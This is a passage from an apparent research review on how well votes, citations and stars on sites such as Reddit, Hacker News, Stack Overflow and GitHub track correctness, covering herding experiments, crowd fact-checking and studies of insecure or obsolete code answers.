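Stoddard tried to find out how much unequal exposure distorts scores. He defined a link's quality as the score it would have received if the site had shown every link to the same number of people, with votes and comments hidden. This definition removes the effect of unequal exposure but still reflects the audience's tastes, so it doesn't measure truth.

To estimate it, he recorded votes and positions on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014. Links move up and down the page over time, so a regression can separate the votes a link gets because of its position from those it would get anywhere on the page. As a check, he applied the method to an earlier experiment on music downloads, in which one group of users had seen the songs in random order. The method predicted the songs' relative popularity in that group well.

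Stoddard found a rank correlation of 0.80 between estimated quality and score on Hacker News. On the five subreddits he studied, it ranged from 0.54 for r/worldnews to 0.75 for r/todayilearned. Mediocre links rarely ended up among the most popular. However, he estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, which probably raises the correlation. He also had to leave out links that almost nobody voted on. Of about 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News in the period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

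If these correlations are a fair guide, uneven exposure multiplies both weights in the vote model by between 0.54 and 0.80. Halving the weights, as in the earlier example, would then be slightly too pessimistic even for r/worldnews.

### Laypeople who rate accuracy

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, studied a crowd that was asked to judge truth. Facebook supplied 207 articles of the kind it would send to fact-checkers. Its systems had favoured articles that concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or were spreading widely. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read only the headline and opening of 20 randomly chosen articles and rated them on seven scales related to accuracy. Three professional fact-checkers researched every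 article in detail.

The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The researchers also averaged the ratings of small groups of laypeople, balanced between the political parties, who could see the publisher's name. The average rating of eight laypeople had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and with 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66. Comparing these figures with 0.62 favors the crowd somewhat, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than a single fact-checker's ratings. When the researchers paired a true article with one that was not, a group of 26 laypeople rated the true one higher 86 percent of the time.

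Groups larger than 26 did hardly any better. Shared errors would produce such a ceiling, but so would disagreement among the fact-checkers, who gave three different verdicts on 8.7 percent of the articles. The crowd rated the true article higher 90 to 92 percent of the time on the 102 articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, but 74 to 78 percent of the time on the other 105.

These raters were not experts, had no chance to research the claims, and lost little by being wrong. But they worked separately, on articles the researchers assigned, and they answered a question about accuracy. For news, what people are rating and who chooses the raters may matter more than expertise. This offers little reassurance about likes, because the same people scrolling through Facebook would choose what to react to and would react for their own reasons.

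Later work generally supports the result for accuracy ratings. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) cites several experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts came close to the accuracy of experts. Platforms that now use such groups do not rely on raw votes either. On X, for example, a user's fact-check appears on a post only after a diverse group of users agrees it is helpful, according to *Trust the crowd*.

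### Experts against Reddit's votes

The subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, where users ask for simple explanations of complicated things, is closer to the sources of training data. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) collected questions and answers posted there and on r/AskHistorians in the second half of 2021. They hired experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, and showed them a highly upvoted answer next to one with fewer upvotes. The experts preferred the highly upvoted answer 62.4 percent of the time, averaged over the fields.

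That is better than chance, but not by much. It is also close to the 59 percent of the time that the paid judges of Zellers and colleagues sided with Reddit's top-scoring advice over the runner-up. The result varied a great deal by field:

| Field | Experts | How often they preferred the highly upvoted answer |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 76.7% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 60% |
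| Law | 1 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 50% |
| Technology and computer science | 1 | 40% |

The differences between fields may well be due to chance. There were ten pairs of answers for most fields and five for history, so the 40 percent for technology means that one person chose the more popular answer four times out of ten. The experts also disagreed with one another about which answer was better, so even votes based entirely on quality would not have matched all of them. They judged answers as a whole, so the figure measures agreement with expert taste as well as with the facts.

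Xu and colleagues also compared 50 written justifications that their experts gave for their choices with 50 from the non-expert raters of an earlier project, although the two groups had judged different questions. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Non-experts were far more likely to be swayed by whether an answer was short and contained specific details. Both groups put the same emphasis on how easy an answer was to follow, which was the most common deciding factor for each. A reader can judge clarity without knowing the subject, so it would make sense if ordinary Reddit voters reward it too.

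Accuracy takes longer to judge. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), the people comparing answers from r/explainlikeimfive, mostly computer science graduate students, took about two minutes per pair. They could use Wikipedia, but said they were often unfamiliar with the topic and found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct. Reddit users presumably spend even less time before voting, and people often visit a forum for simple explanations because they don't know the answer.

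### A crowd with money at stake

Members of r/WallStreetBets, a subreddit for risky bets on shares, can lose money when they are wrong. Some of them post long "due diligence" reports that argue for buying or selling a particular share, and readers can check the advice against later prices. In January 2021 users of the forum helped drive up the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer, which forced investors who had bet against the company to buy its shares at a loss. The forum grew from 1.7 million members to about 8.5 million within days.

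*Place Your Bets* (Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues, 2024) compares reports from before and after the GameStop episode. Before it, the recommendations predicted both returns and news about companies' cash flows. In a 2021 version of the paper, summarised in LeCompte's *Wallstreetbets Contributors and Users Skilled?*, the buy recommendations among 1,878 reports from 2018 to 2020 beat comparable shares by 3.92 percent over the following month. After the episode, the recommendations lost their predictive power. Far more reports now recommended shares because they were attracting attention or because mass buying might push up the price, and accuracy fell mostly in those reports.

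Returns are an imperfect test of whether the forum's advice was right, because readers can raise a share's price by following it. They cannot raise a company's cash flow this way, so the cash-flow result is better evidence that the earlier reports contained real information. The influx of new members is a plausible cause of the decline, but professional traders may also have started watching the forum and acting on its good ideas first. The finding covers the reports in general, so it does not show whether the most upvoted ones were the most accurate.

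Other researchers disagree about whether the forum was ever a good guide. *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023) found that its recommendations kept up with those of the best investment banks, and in some cases beat them on average returns. Wildi's Oxford thesis, *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?*, found little or no signal about future prices except for shares the forum had made famous, such as GameStop. If Bradley and colleagues are right, a site can go from informative to uninformative within a short time without changing its voting rules. A dataset that applies one vote threshold to all years would not reflect that.

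Having money at stake may not push people toward the truth. Members who already own a share gain when others buy it, whether or not the argument for buying is sound, so they have a reason to write and vote for whatever is most persuasive.

### Citations as votes by experts

Scientists seem to meet most of the conditions. They know their field, can often check a claim, and put their names to what they write. They also have their own popularity signal in citation counts.

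*Pandora's Box* summarises a study by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy that compared citations with the results of three projects that repeated published experiments. In psychology, 39 percent of the repeated studies gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals. Of 18 economics studies, 61 percent replicated, as did 62 percent of 21 studies published in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received more citations than those that replicated, and this difference did not change after the failures became public.

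Yet when the replication projects asked experts beforehand which findings would hold up, their predictions were good, so the knowledge existed but citations did not reflect it. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, published in 2015, offers the explanation that scientists choose papers to cite mainly for their usefulness in persuading readers, and less for their validity. Surprising results probably also attract more citations and are less likely to be true, which would be an example of the negative correlation between appeal and correctness.

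The evidence that citations favour false findings is weaker. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* concludes only that citations do not predict whether a result replicates. A replication can also fail because of its own flaws. Scientists do seem to react to failed replications eventually, though only slightly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate goes with a 14 percent fall in citations over 14 years.

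| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Evidence against, or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Voters answer a question about truth | 26 laypeople rated the true article higher 86% of the time (Allen and colleagues); experts predicted replications well (*Pandora's Box*) | Nobody compared the same people's accuracy ratings with their likes |
| Voters can check the claim | Experts who spent 15 to 30 minutes per question cited factual accuracy more often than non-experts did (Xu and colleagues) | Laypeople did well from headlines and openings alone (Allen and colleagues) |
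| Voters judge independently | At a correlation of 0.1, 101 votes are worth about 9; AI agents that saw one another's answers gave less varied ones (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | No direct measurement of the correlation between voters on Reddit or Stack Exchange |
| Voters know the field | Reports on r/WallStreetBets stopped predicting returns after the 2021 influx (Bradley and colleagues) | The influx may not be the cause; small lay crowds came close to fact-checkers (Allen and colleagues) |
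| Voters lose something by being wrong | r/WallStreetBets reports predicted returns and cash-flow news before 2021 (Bradley and colleagues) | Wildi found little or no signal; owners of a share also gain by persuading others |
| Posts get similar exposure | Score and estimated quality correlate at 0.54 to 0.80 among links that got attention (Stoddard) | Quality here means the audience's approval, and the estimate leaves out ignored links |

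## What moves votes besides correctness?

A post can have a high score because it is good or because a few early votes attracted later ones. You can't tell which from the final score alone. Several research teams have therefore cast extra votes on randomly chosen posts on real sites and tracked the results. The posts with an extra vote were on average no better than the others, so any later difference comes from the vote or from chance. These experiments are also the most direct test of the jury theorem's assumption that voters judge independently. The evidence on how wording affects votes is weaker, because most of it only compares posts that did well with posts that did badly.

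### The same songs in separate worlds

Experts routinely fail to predict hit songs, even though hits are many times more successful than average songs, which suggests that they are much better. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) examined this puzzle using a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them, and download them.

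Some participants saw only the band and song names, while the others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided those who saw counts into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so each was a separate run of the same process.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose without seeing counts, and a song's success varied from world to world. The songs that the independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did very well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere. In the first run of the experiment, the songs appeared in random positions. In the second, people who saw the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much as Reddit arranges comments. Inequality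 and unpredictability were both greater with the sorted column.

A later run with participants who differed considerably in background and preferences gave similar results. However, participants in these experiments were downloading songs, which can't be correct or incorrect, and the researchers defined quality by the taste of people who chose alone. The experiments show that visible counts can pull a crowd away from its own preferences, but not whether the same happens when some options are wrong.

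### One early vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik et al. (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site an early upvote or downvote. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed site that works much like Reddit. The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it too, and these comments ended with ratings 25 percent higher on average. An early downvote attracted more downvotes but also corrective upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out.

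An extra vote could raise a score by changing how people vote or which people vote. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his website, Taylor (2013) explains how he and his co-authors tried to separate these effects by following the same users over time. They found little sign that an upvote attracted more positive voters. But the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least some people judged a comment differently because of one stranger's vote.

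The effect depended on the subject. Stories about politics, business, and culture and society showed herding after an upvote, while those about IT, economics, general news and "fun" did not. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who trains on votes from technical sites. But the difference between business and economics is hard to explain simply. Matthew Jackson, an economist whom MIT News asked about the study, wondered whether the effect was related to how subjective or emotional a topic is.

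Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested how a single early vote affects final scores on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Another program did the same for new comments on posts that were gaining popularity. Four days later, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11 percent on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5 percent. For comments, an upvote made no significant difference to the average final score, but a downvote lowered it by 37 percent.

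The two experiments found different effects for downvotes, probably because the sites ordered comments differently. On the site that Muchnik et al. used, newer comments came first whatever their score, so a downvoted comment stayed in view and readers who thought the vote unfair could correct it. Reddit used votes to order comments and showed only the first 200 by default, which could hide a downvoted comment from readers who might have corrected the vote. Glenski and Weninger suspect that in a long discussion, a single downvote was enough to put a new comment out of sight.

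The effect was concentrated among posts that were already doing well. At least half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less, where an 11 percent increase is at most about 0.2 votes. An upvoted post was 24.6 percent more likely than an untouched one to reach a score of 2,000, though this estimate is rough because few posts get that far. Herding therefore has little effect on a dataset that keeps every post with a score of 3 or more, and much more on one that keeps only the most upvoted posts. The single added vote can still matter at a low threshold, by lifting a post from 2 to 3.

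People seem unaware of these influences on their votes. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted.

In *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues gave one or two upvotes to randomly chosen new Stack Overflow questions between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Four weeks later, the upvoted questions had about 16 percent more views than the others. Among questions that had no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points. The researchers detected no further effect from a second upvote, but their sample was too small to rule one out. The comparison is also imperfect, because the questions without an extra vote already had more views and answers at the first measurement.

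The extra votes also changed what people wrote afterwards. Users whose question had received an upvote were 6.3 percent more likely to ask another within four weeks, and 12.9 percent more likely to answer somebody else's. The effect on asking had disappeared after twelve weeks, but the effect on answering was still 6.4 percent. Wachs and colleagues also describe a Reddit experiment in which people who received awards went on to post more, and their new posts were similar to the ones that had won them the award. Votes therefore help determine which text gets written, as well as which text passes a dataset builder's filter.

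| Experiment | What the researchers randomised | Reaction measured | Followed for | Agreement with other experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues, music site | Whether people saw earlier download counts | Downloads | Length of the experiment | Similar results in a later run with different participants |
| Muchnik et al., unnamed news site | An early vote on comments | Votes | Within a five-month study | Upvotes also raised the scores of Reddit posts; the correction of downvotes did not recur on Reddit |
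| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit | A vote on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments | Votes | Four days | See the row above |
| Wachs and colleagues, Stack Overflow | Upvotes on 22,856 questions | Views, answers, the asker's later activity | Four to twelve weeks | A separate experiment with upvotes on answers found 15% more answering afterwards |

### Position, timing and depth

Votes and visibility reinforce each other, and Stoddard's estimates gave an idea of how much this distorts final scores on Reddit and Hacker News. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to correct for it vote by vote, using the order in which votes arrived in 120 Stack Exchange communities. In their model, the chance that a vote on an answer is an upvote depends on

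q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its rank on the page. The total is the log-odds of an upvote, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of an upvote to the chance of a downvote. For each community, the researchers estimated λ, which measures how much voters follow earlier votes, and β, which measures how much an answer's position on the page influences them.

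The form of the last term makes rank matter most at the top. Falling from first place to second lowers it by β/6, as much as falling from second place to fifth. If β were 1, a made-up value, an answer that 70 percent of its voters upvoted in first place would get upvotes from 66 percent in second place, all else equal. The difference is small for a single vote but adds up, because each upvote raises R for the next voter and helps the answer keep its place.

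If two answers to a question each have three upvotes, but one got them all in first place and the other in second, the model rates the second-place answer more highly because its votes were harder to get. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, to judge the quality of answers and the tone of the comments on them. The corrected ranking agreed with those judgements better than the sites' own rankings did. This is limited support, since a language model may itself favour well-presented answers. The data also include only votes cast, so they don't show who read an answer without voting.

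The estimated tendency to agree with earlier votes varied widely between communities. It was strong on mathematics and statistics sites and almost absent on the "meta" sites, where users discuss how a community should run. Liu and colleagues attribute the agreement in mathematics to the subject being exact and provable. If they are right, some of what looks like herding is people checking the same proof and reaching the same conclusion, as Condorcet's voters are supposed to. Only a randomised experiment could separate this from imitation.

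In *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM*, Zayats and Ostendorf (2017) trained models on 4.1 million comments from r/askwomen, r/askmen and r/politics to predict which of eight levels of karma each comment would reach. Some versions didn't use the comment's words, only its setting, including how long after the original post it appeared, how many comments came before it, how deep in the thread it was and how many replies it received. Other versions used both.

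The researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 100 with F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the target comments and raises few false alarms. Their best model without the words scored 54.6, 52.1 and 47.9 on the three subreddits. Adding the words raised these scores to 56.4, 54.8 and 50.4, gains of 1.8 to 2.7 points. Comments that came late or received no replies were often easy to recognize as low-karma from the setting alone.

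A comment's words may matter more to its score than these results suggest, because the number of replies partly depends on what the comment says. The models also used only the first 100 words of each comment, averaged in a way that ignored word order, so they could not tell true statements from false ones or recognize most jokes. The results do show that a comment's place in the discussion and the response it drew together predict its score fairly well. Dolma's vote threshold is therefore likely to remove many late corrections.

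Comments succeed or fail quickly, which makes this worse. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, a vote on a post had about the same effect whether it came immediately or an hour later. A vote on a comment had less effect the later it came, and upvotes on comments made no clear difference after an hour.

Communities also vary in how generously they vote. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) collected discussions with at least 100 comments from eight subreddits. The share of comments with a score of zero or below was 7.5 percent in r/askwomen, 9.1 percent in r/askscience, 20.8 percent in r/politics, and 23.6 percent in r/worldnews, by far the largest subreddit of the eight. A single score threshold for all of Reddit is therefore harder to meet in some subreddits than in others, for reasons that may have nothing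 to do with accuracy. Large communities have more voters to lift a comment over the threshold, but quarrelsome ones also have more people to vote it down.

### Agreement with the group

Political forums are a likely place to find votes that reward agreement. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (2021), a study of Clinton and Trump supporters, treats a comment's score as strongly dependent on the subreddit. A comment that did well on r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, would probably do badly where most users opposed him. If so, the same factual claim about Trump could pass a vote threshold in one subreddit and fail it in another, whether or not it is correct.

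Political content also seems to attract more votes on average. *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (2018) found that Reddit posts with political memes had an average score of 224.7, compared with 124.9 for posts with other memes. The medians were close, at 5 and 4, so the gap in the averages came from a minority of posts with very high scores. The gap could simply reflect the size of the political subreddits. Posts with racist memes scored lower than the others, with an average of 94.8 and a median of 3, but a typical one would still have just met WebText's threshold if it had been a link to a page of text.

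Some communities have changed what a vote means. On r/unpopularopinion, according to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), an automatic message asks readers to upvote well-written unpopular opinions and downvote badly written or popular ones. A reader who follows this will upvote a claim they think is false. A dataset builder who applies one vote threshold to all of Reddit counts that vote the same as an upvote for a correct answer on r/askscience.

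Votes can also track how closely writing matches a community's style. Tran and Ostendorf built a statistical model of how people write in each of eight subreddits. The model kept several hundred common words and jargon terms and replaced all other words with their parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb", so that it would learn style more than topic. Discussions that matched their subreddit's style had higher karma in all eight, with rank correlations from 0.13 in r/fitness to 0.53 in r/politics. Matching the subreddit's usual topics was not associated with higher karma, and in several subreddits it was associated with lower karma.

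The style measure covered each original post together with all its comments, so a close match in style may partly be an effect of popularity, for example if popular discussions attract regulars. But individual users whose comments were closer in style to the subreddit also had more highly rated comments, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.45. The most successful active users, those with at least 100 comments scoring over 100 each in one subreddit, took part in a median of three communities, compared with six for the least successful. Regulars may learn what pleases an audience, or people may do best where they know the subject.

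### Jokes, anger and packaging

The experiments above randomised votes and download counts, not the wording of posts, so claims about jokes and outrage on these sites rest on observation. Zhou and colleagues saw humour do well on Reddit. Zayats and Ostendorf likewise remark that comments are often popular because of a witty analogy, and that understanding the joke takes knowledge of the world that their models lacked.

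Anger's effect on votes is harder to predict, because people react to it differently. Zayats and Ostendorf point out that some comments with many replies are controversial or have a very negative score, which is consistent with the link that Dolma's builders saw between low scores and heated exchanges. A Reddit comment that infuriates half its readers and delights the other half can end with a score near zero, but the same comment would do well if measured by replies, or by likes on a site with no dislike button. GitHub stars also leave out disapproval. Findings about what people share or click on therefore don't automatically carry over to Reddit karma.

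Titles also affect votes, particularly for links. Tran and Ostendorf mention a 2013 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues of content that people had submitted to Reddit more than once, which found that the title played a substantial role in how popular the content became. Resubmissions make a useful comparison because the content stays the same while the title, time and community change. The finding is awkward for WebText because the title that won the votes is on Reddit and not in the model's training data.

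A confident tone might also win votes, since it is easier to notice than an error. The closest evidence so far is from Xu and colleagues, whose non-expert raters were easily swayed by specific details. Readers who cannot check an answer's figures may take their precision as a sign of knowledge, even if every figure is wrong. But the study did not vary the details while keeping the rest of the answer the same, so it is a guess that the details themselves win votes.

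### Clarity and fit as part of quality

Some of the things besides correctness that move votes are also part of what makes an answer good. An accurate answer is no use if nobody can follow it, and Xu and colleagues found that experts value clear writing too. A good title helps the right readers find a page. On r/askscience, writing like the community may mean using its technical terms correctly, which is hard to do without some knowledge of science.

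A post's position and earlier votes also partly reflect its quality, so a correction that removed everything associated with rank would remove some useful information too. Following earlier voters can even be sensible for a reader who doesn't know which answer is right. But that reader's vote adds no new information, even though it raises the count by one.

Votes for clarity are useful if the model is supposed to learn to explain things clearly, and a popular answer may then be a good demonstration of how to write. They are much less useful for choosing between two clear answers that contradict each other. If the wrong answer is easier to explain, readers' preference for better writing will lead the builder to choose it.

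## Do Stack Overflow scores and GitHub stars mark correct and secure code?

Votes ought to be most reliable for code, because a programmer can paste an answer into a project and see whether it works, while a reader who doubts an answer about history has to look it up. Stack Overflow's voters also usually know something about the field, and they waste their own time if they misjudge an answer.

Running the code is a limited check, though. Most code on Stack Overflow comes as short snippets that readers have to fit into their own programs. *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?* cites earlier studies that found most of these snippets don't compile as posted. A reader who gets one working knows that it worked once, on one machine, with the inputs they tried, but not what it does when an attacker supplies the input, when the program runs for a month, or when a new version of the language comes out.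 Readers who all try a snippet in the same way will miss the same faults.

### Code that works because it switches off a protection

Apps usually send data to a server over a connection encrypted with TLS. The server first presents a certificate to prove its identity, and if the app's check of that certificate fails, the connection stops with an error. Many developers have asked on Stack Overflow how to get rid of this error. A common answer replaces the check with methods that do nothing, so the app accepts every certificate. The error disappears and the data is still encrypted, but anyone who can intercept the connection can present their own certificate and read everything. Ordinary use won't reveal the problem, because the code still runs.

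Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined whether votes reveal insecure answers. They searched Stack Overflow for Java code that uses security libraries and found 25,855 snippets. Because that was too many to read, they kept only code that appeared in similar form at least twice and labelled the remaining 8,690 snippets by hand. They counted a snippet as insecure if it had any fault on a fixed list, such as accepting all certificates, using a broken algorithm, or writing the encryption key into the code itself. They counted an answer as insecure if it contained at least one insecure snippet. Of the 1,429 answers that contained security code, 644 (45 percent) were insecure.

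| Purpose of the code | Insecure answers | Average score of secure answers | Average score of insecure answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (SSL/TLS) | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Public-key encryption | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hashing | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |
| All answers | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |

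Insecure answers have higher average scores, but the p-values don't support the conclusion that programmers prefer insecure code. They come from a test of whether insecure answers tend to rank higher when all the answers are ranked by score. A p-value of 0.97 means that the test found practically no such tendency. The gap between the averages of 14 and 5 therefore probably comes from a minority of insecure answers with very high scores, perhaps only a handful. The one significant result, for random numbers, is based on about 30 answers.

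Filtering training data with a low vote threshold would therefore let in secure and insecure answers at about the same rate. Keeping only the most upvoted answers could be worse, if the answers with very high scores are in fact mostly insecure.

Chen and colleagues offer several reasons why insecure answers score so well. The insecure fix is often shorter and simpler than the secure one, so it appeals more to somebody with a deadline. Insecure answers also tend to be slightly older, so they have had more time to collect votes. Some were acceptable when people voted for them. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used the hashing algorithm MD5 and four used TLS 1.0, which the researchers say were found to be broken in 2011 and 2012.

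Stack Overflow's other marks of approval were little better at identifying secure answers. Askers can mark one answer to their question as accepted, and they had accepted 38 percent of the secure answers and 37 percent of the insecure ones. Users who wrote secure answers had more reputation points on average (18,654 against 14,678), but the groups overlapped so much that the researchers called the difference negligible. Of the 208 answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, 71 (34 percent) were insecure, compared with 47 percent of everyone else's. (The paper's introduction gives 26 of 72, a similar share.) Reputation thus seems to carry some information about security.

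### Warnings under popular answers

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, traced insecure code from Stack Overflow into Android apps. Two reviewers labelled 1,360 snippets from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They marked 420 as insecure, counting only code that was definitely vulnerable. The team trained a classifier on these labels, and it classed 1,161 of 3,834 snippets from questions and answers as insecure. They searched 1.3 million free apps from Google Play for code with the same structure, constants and calls to security functions as the snippets.

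They found insecure snippets in 196,403 apps, or 15 percent. A single snippet, with empty certificate checks like those described above, accounted for 180,388 of them. A match doesn't prove that a developer copied from Stack Overflow, since both copies could come from a third source. Of the 200,672 apps that matched any snippet, 198,347 matched code in a question and 40,786 matched code in an answer. People often include code in a question because something is wrong with it, and Stack Overflow asks voters to reward a question for research effort. The Pile's Stack Exchange data includes questions as well as top answers, so its threshold for answers doesn't keep such code out.

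Secure and insecure answers had nearly the same average score, 4.8 and 4.4. Surprisingly, insecure answers with a comment warning about the flaw averaged 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without a warning. Both figures are above 4.4, so this comparison must cover only some of the insecure answers, probably those whose code appeared in apps.

The warnings probably don't cause the higher scores, since a popular answer has more readers who might spot the flaw and comment on it. Answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, against 10,001 for those without. But that is a factor of 1.7, while the scores differ by a factor of 2.5, so views can't easily explain the whole gap. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues point out that someone who posts a warning can downvote only once, while everyone for whom the code worked can upvote. They also cite research by Acar et al. in which developers preferred code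 that worked over code that was secure, even for security tasks.

Dividing scores by views doesn't make votes a reliable measure of security either. In the Android sample, secure answers earned about 1.1 points per thousand views and insecure ones about 0.5. In Chen and colleagues' sample, insecure answers earned slightly more, about 0.4 compared with 0.3 for secure ones.

Snippets with warnings also appeared in more apps than snippets without them, so the warnings don't seem to have deterred many developers. A dataset builder who collects the answers without their comments gets the flawed code without the warnings.

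### Code that works until the program grows

Some faults cause problems even without an attacker. A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions it offers other programs, and many of these functions come with rules, such as closing a file after writing to it. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) looked for Stack Overflow posts that break such rules. They inferred the rules from over 380,000 Java projects on GitHub. If projects that call one function usually call another afterwards, a post that omits the second call is suspect. Their tool flagged possible misuse in about 31 percent of 217,818 posts. Accepted or upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the rest.

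An earlier draft of the study, *Are Online Code Examples Reliable?*, covers a smaller sample of 31,801 posts. The tool found possible misuse in 51 percent of the posts that readers had accepted or upvoted, and in 50 percent of the others. Among the accepted or upvoted posts, score did not correlate strongly with misuse. The overall rate was over half in the draft and 31 percent in the published version, so it evidently depends a lot on which functions and rules the researchers check. In both versions, approval by readers made little difference.

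The draft describes two accepted and upvoted answers on writing data to a file. The first never closes the file. This does no harm in a short program, because the operating system closes the file when the program ends. In a long-running program that opens many files, the unclosed ones accumulate until the program can't open any more, and some data may never reach the disk. The second answer closes the file but ignores errors that can occur while writing, for example when another part of the program closes the file first. Someone who tried either answer in a small test program would see it work and might well upvote it.

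The researchers' standard of correctness, like ControlFlag's, has the weakness of treating common practice as right. In the draft's example, programs should close a certain kind of output even after an error, but only 17 percent of the GitHub code that closes it ensures this. The correct pattern came fourteenth in the tool's ranking. The researchers therefore had a person check the patterns before using them.

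### Answers that go out of date

An answer's score counts votes from every year since it was posted, but the software it describes keeps changing. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows an answer about loading common web scripts with a score of 150. A user who found it through Google in 2014 complained that it was "horribly out of date" and less useful than it had been in 2009.

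Researchers searched Stack Overflow comments for words such as "deprecated" or "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that somebody had apparently called obsolete. They checked a random sample of 669 and confirmed that 75 percent were obsolete. Askers had accepted 44.1 percent of the obsolete answers, and the researchers found no case in which an asker later accepted a different answer instead. Of 669 confirmed cases that they examined more closely, only 20.5 percent were updated.

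In 58.4 percent of cases, the comment calling an answer obsolete came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably already out of date when it was posted. Readers seem able to spot old advice quickly in new answers, but far fewer may notice when an established answer goes out of date. The draft on code examples cites a check of 200 accepted answers by Zhou and colleagues (not the Zhou of the LIMA team), which found deprecated functions in 86. Stack Overflow users had pointed this out for only 3 of the 86. If that ratio is typical, a search of the comments finds only a small part of the problem.

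Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish answers that no longer work from those that still work but have a better replacement. Some answers are obsolete only for newer versions of the software and remain correct for people using older ones. A single score can't show that an answer is right for one reader and wrong for another. Users also edit their answers, so studies of a single snapshot can go out of date. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) revisits earlier security research on the site and criticizes some of it for ignoring how snippets change.

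### What readers reward when the code is equally good

For *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (2025), Figl, Kirchner and colleagues built three imitation Stack Overflow threads about Python. Each thread had three answers whose code produced the same or very similar results. Some versions had comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores, and others had none. In total, 91 people rated how helpful each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7.

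Participants rated code higher when it had longer comments above the lines they explain. Those with at most a year of programming experience gave this code an average of 5.60, compared with 4.07 for code without comments. More experienced participants gave averages of 5.48 and 4.39. Short comments at the end of a line raised ratings less. The preference is sensible because comments make code easier to understand and adapt. But the experiment included no faulty code, so it doesn't show whether readers would give incorrect code a lower rating when its comments are clear.

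Part of the study tested whether seeing vote scores affected participants' ratings. Some participants saw a score of 10, 3 or 0 beside each answer, and others saw no scores. Neither the scores nor an answer's position had a detectable effect on the ratings. Figl and colleagues note that this contradicts a larger experiment by Van der Linden et al., in which details such as the score influenced which snippets developers chose, whether secure or insecure. Participants may not have needed shortcuts such as scores because they had only three short answers to read. They also probably took more care rating helpfulness for a study than people take when voting on Stack Overflow.

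On Stack Overflow, the asker's choice of accepted answer seems to sway other voters. Figl and colleagues cite a study by Gantayat et al. in which accepting an answer led people to vote for it over alternatives that previously had similar or higher scores. So the votes on an accepted answer may partly repeat the asker's report that the code worked for them.

### Whether stars track the quality of a project

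A GitHub star is weaker evidence of good code than an upvote on a Stack Overflow answer. Borges and Tulio Valente found that developers mostly star a repository to show appreciation or to find it again. Stars could still be a sign of better code, because a project with many users gets more bug reports and perhaps more volunteers to fix them.

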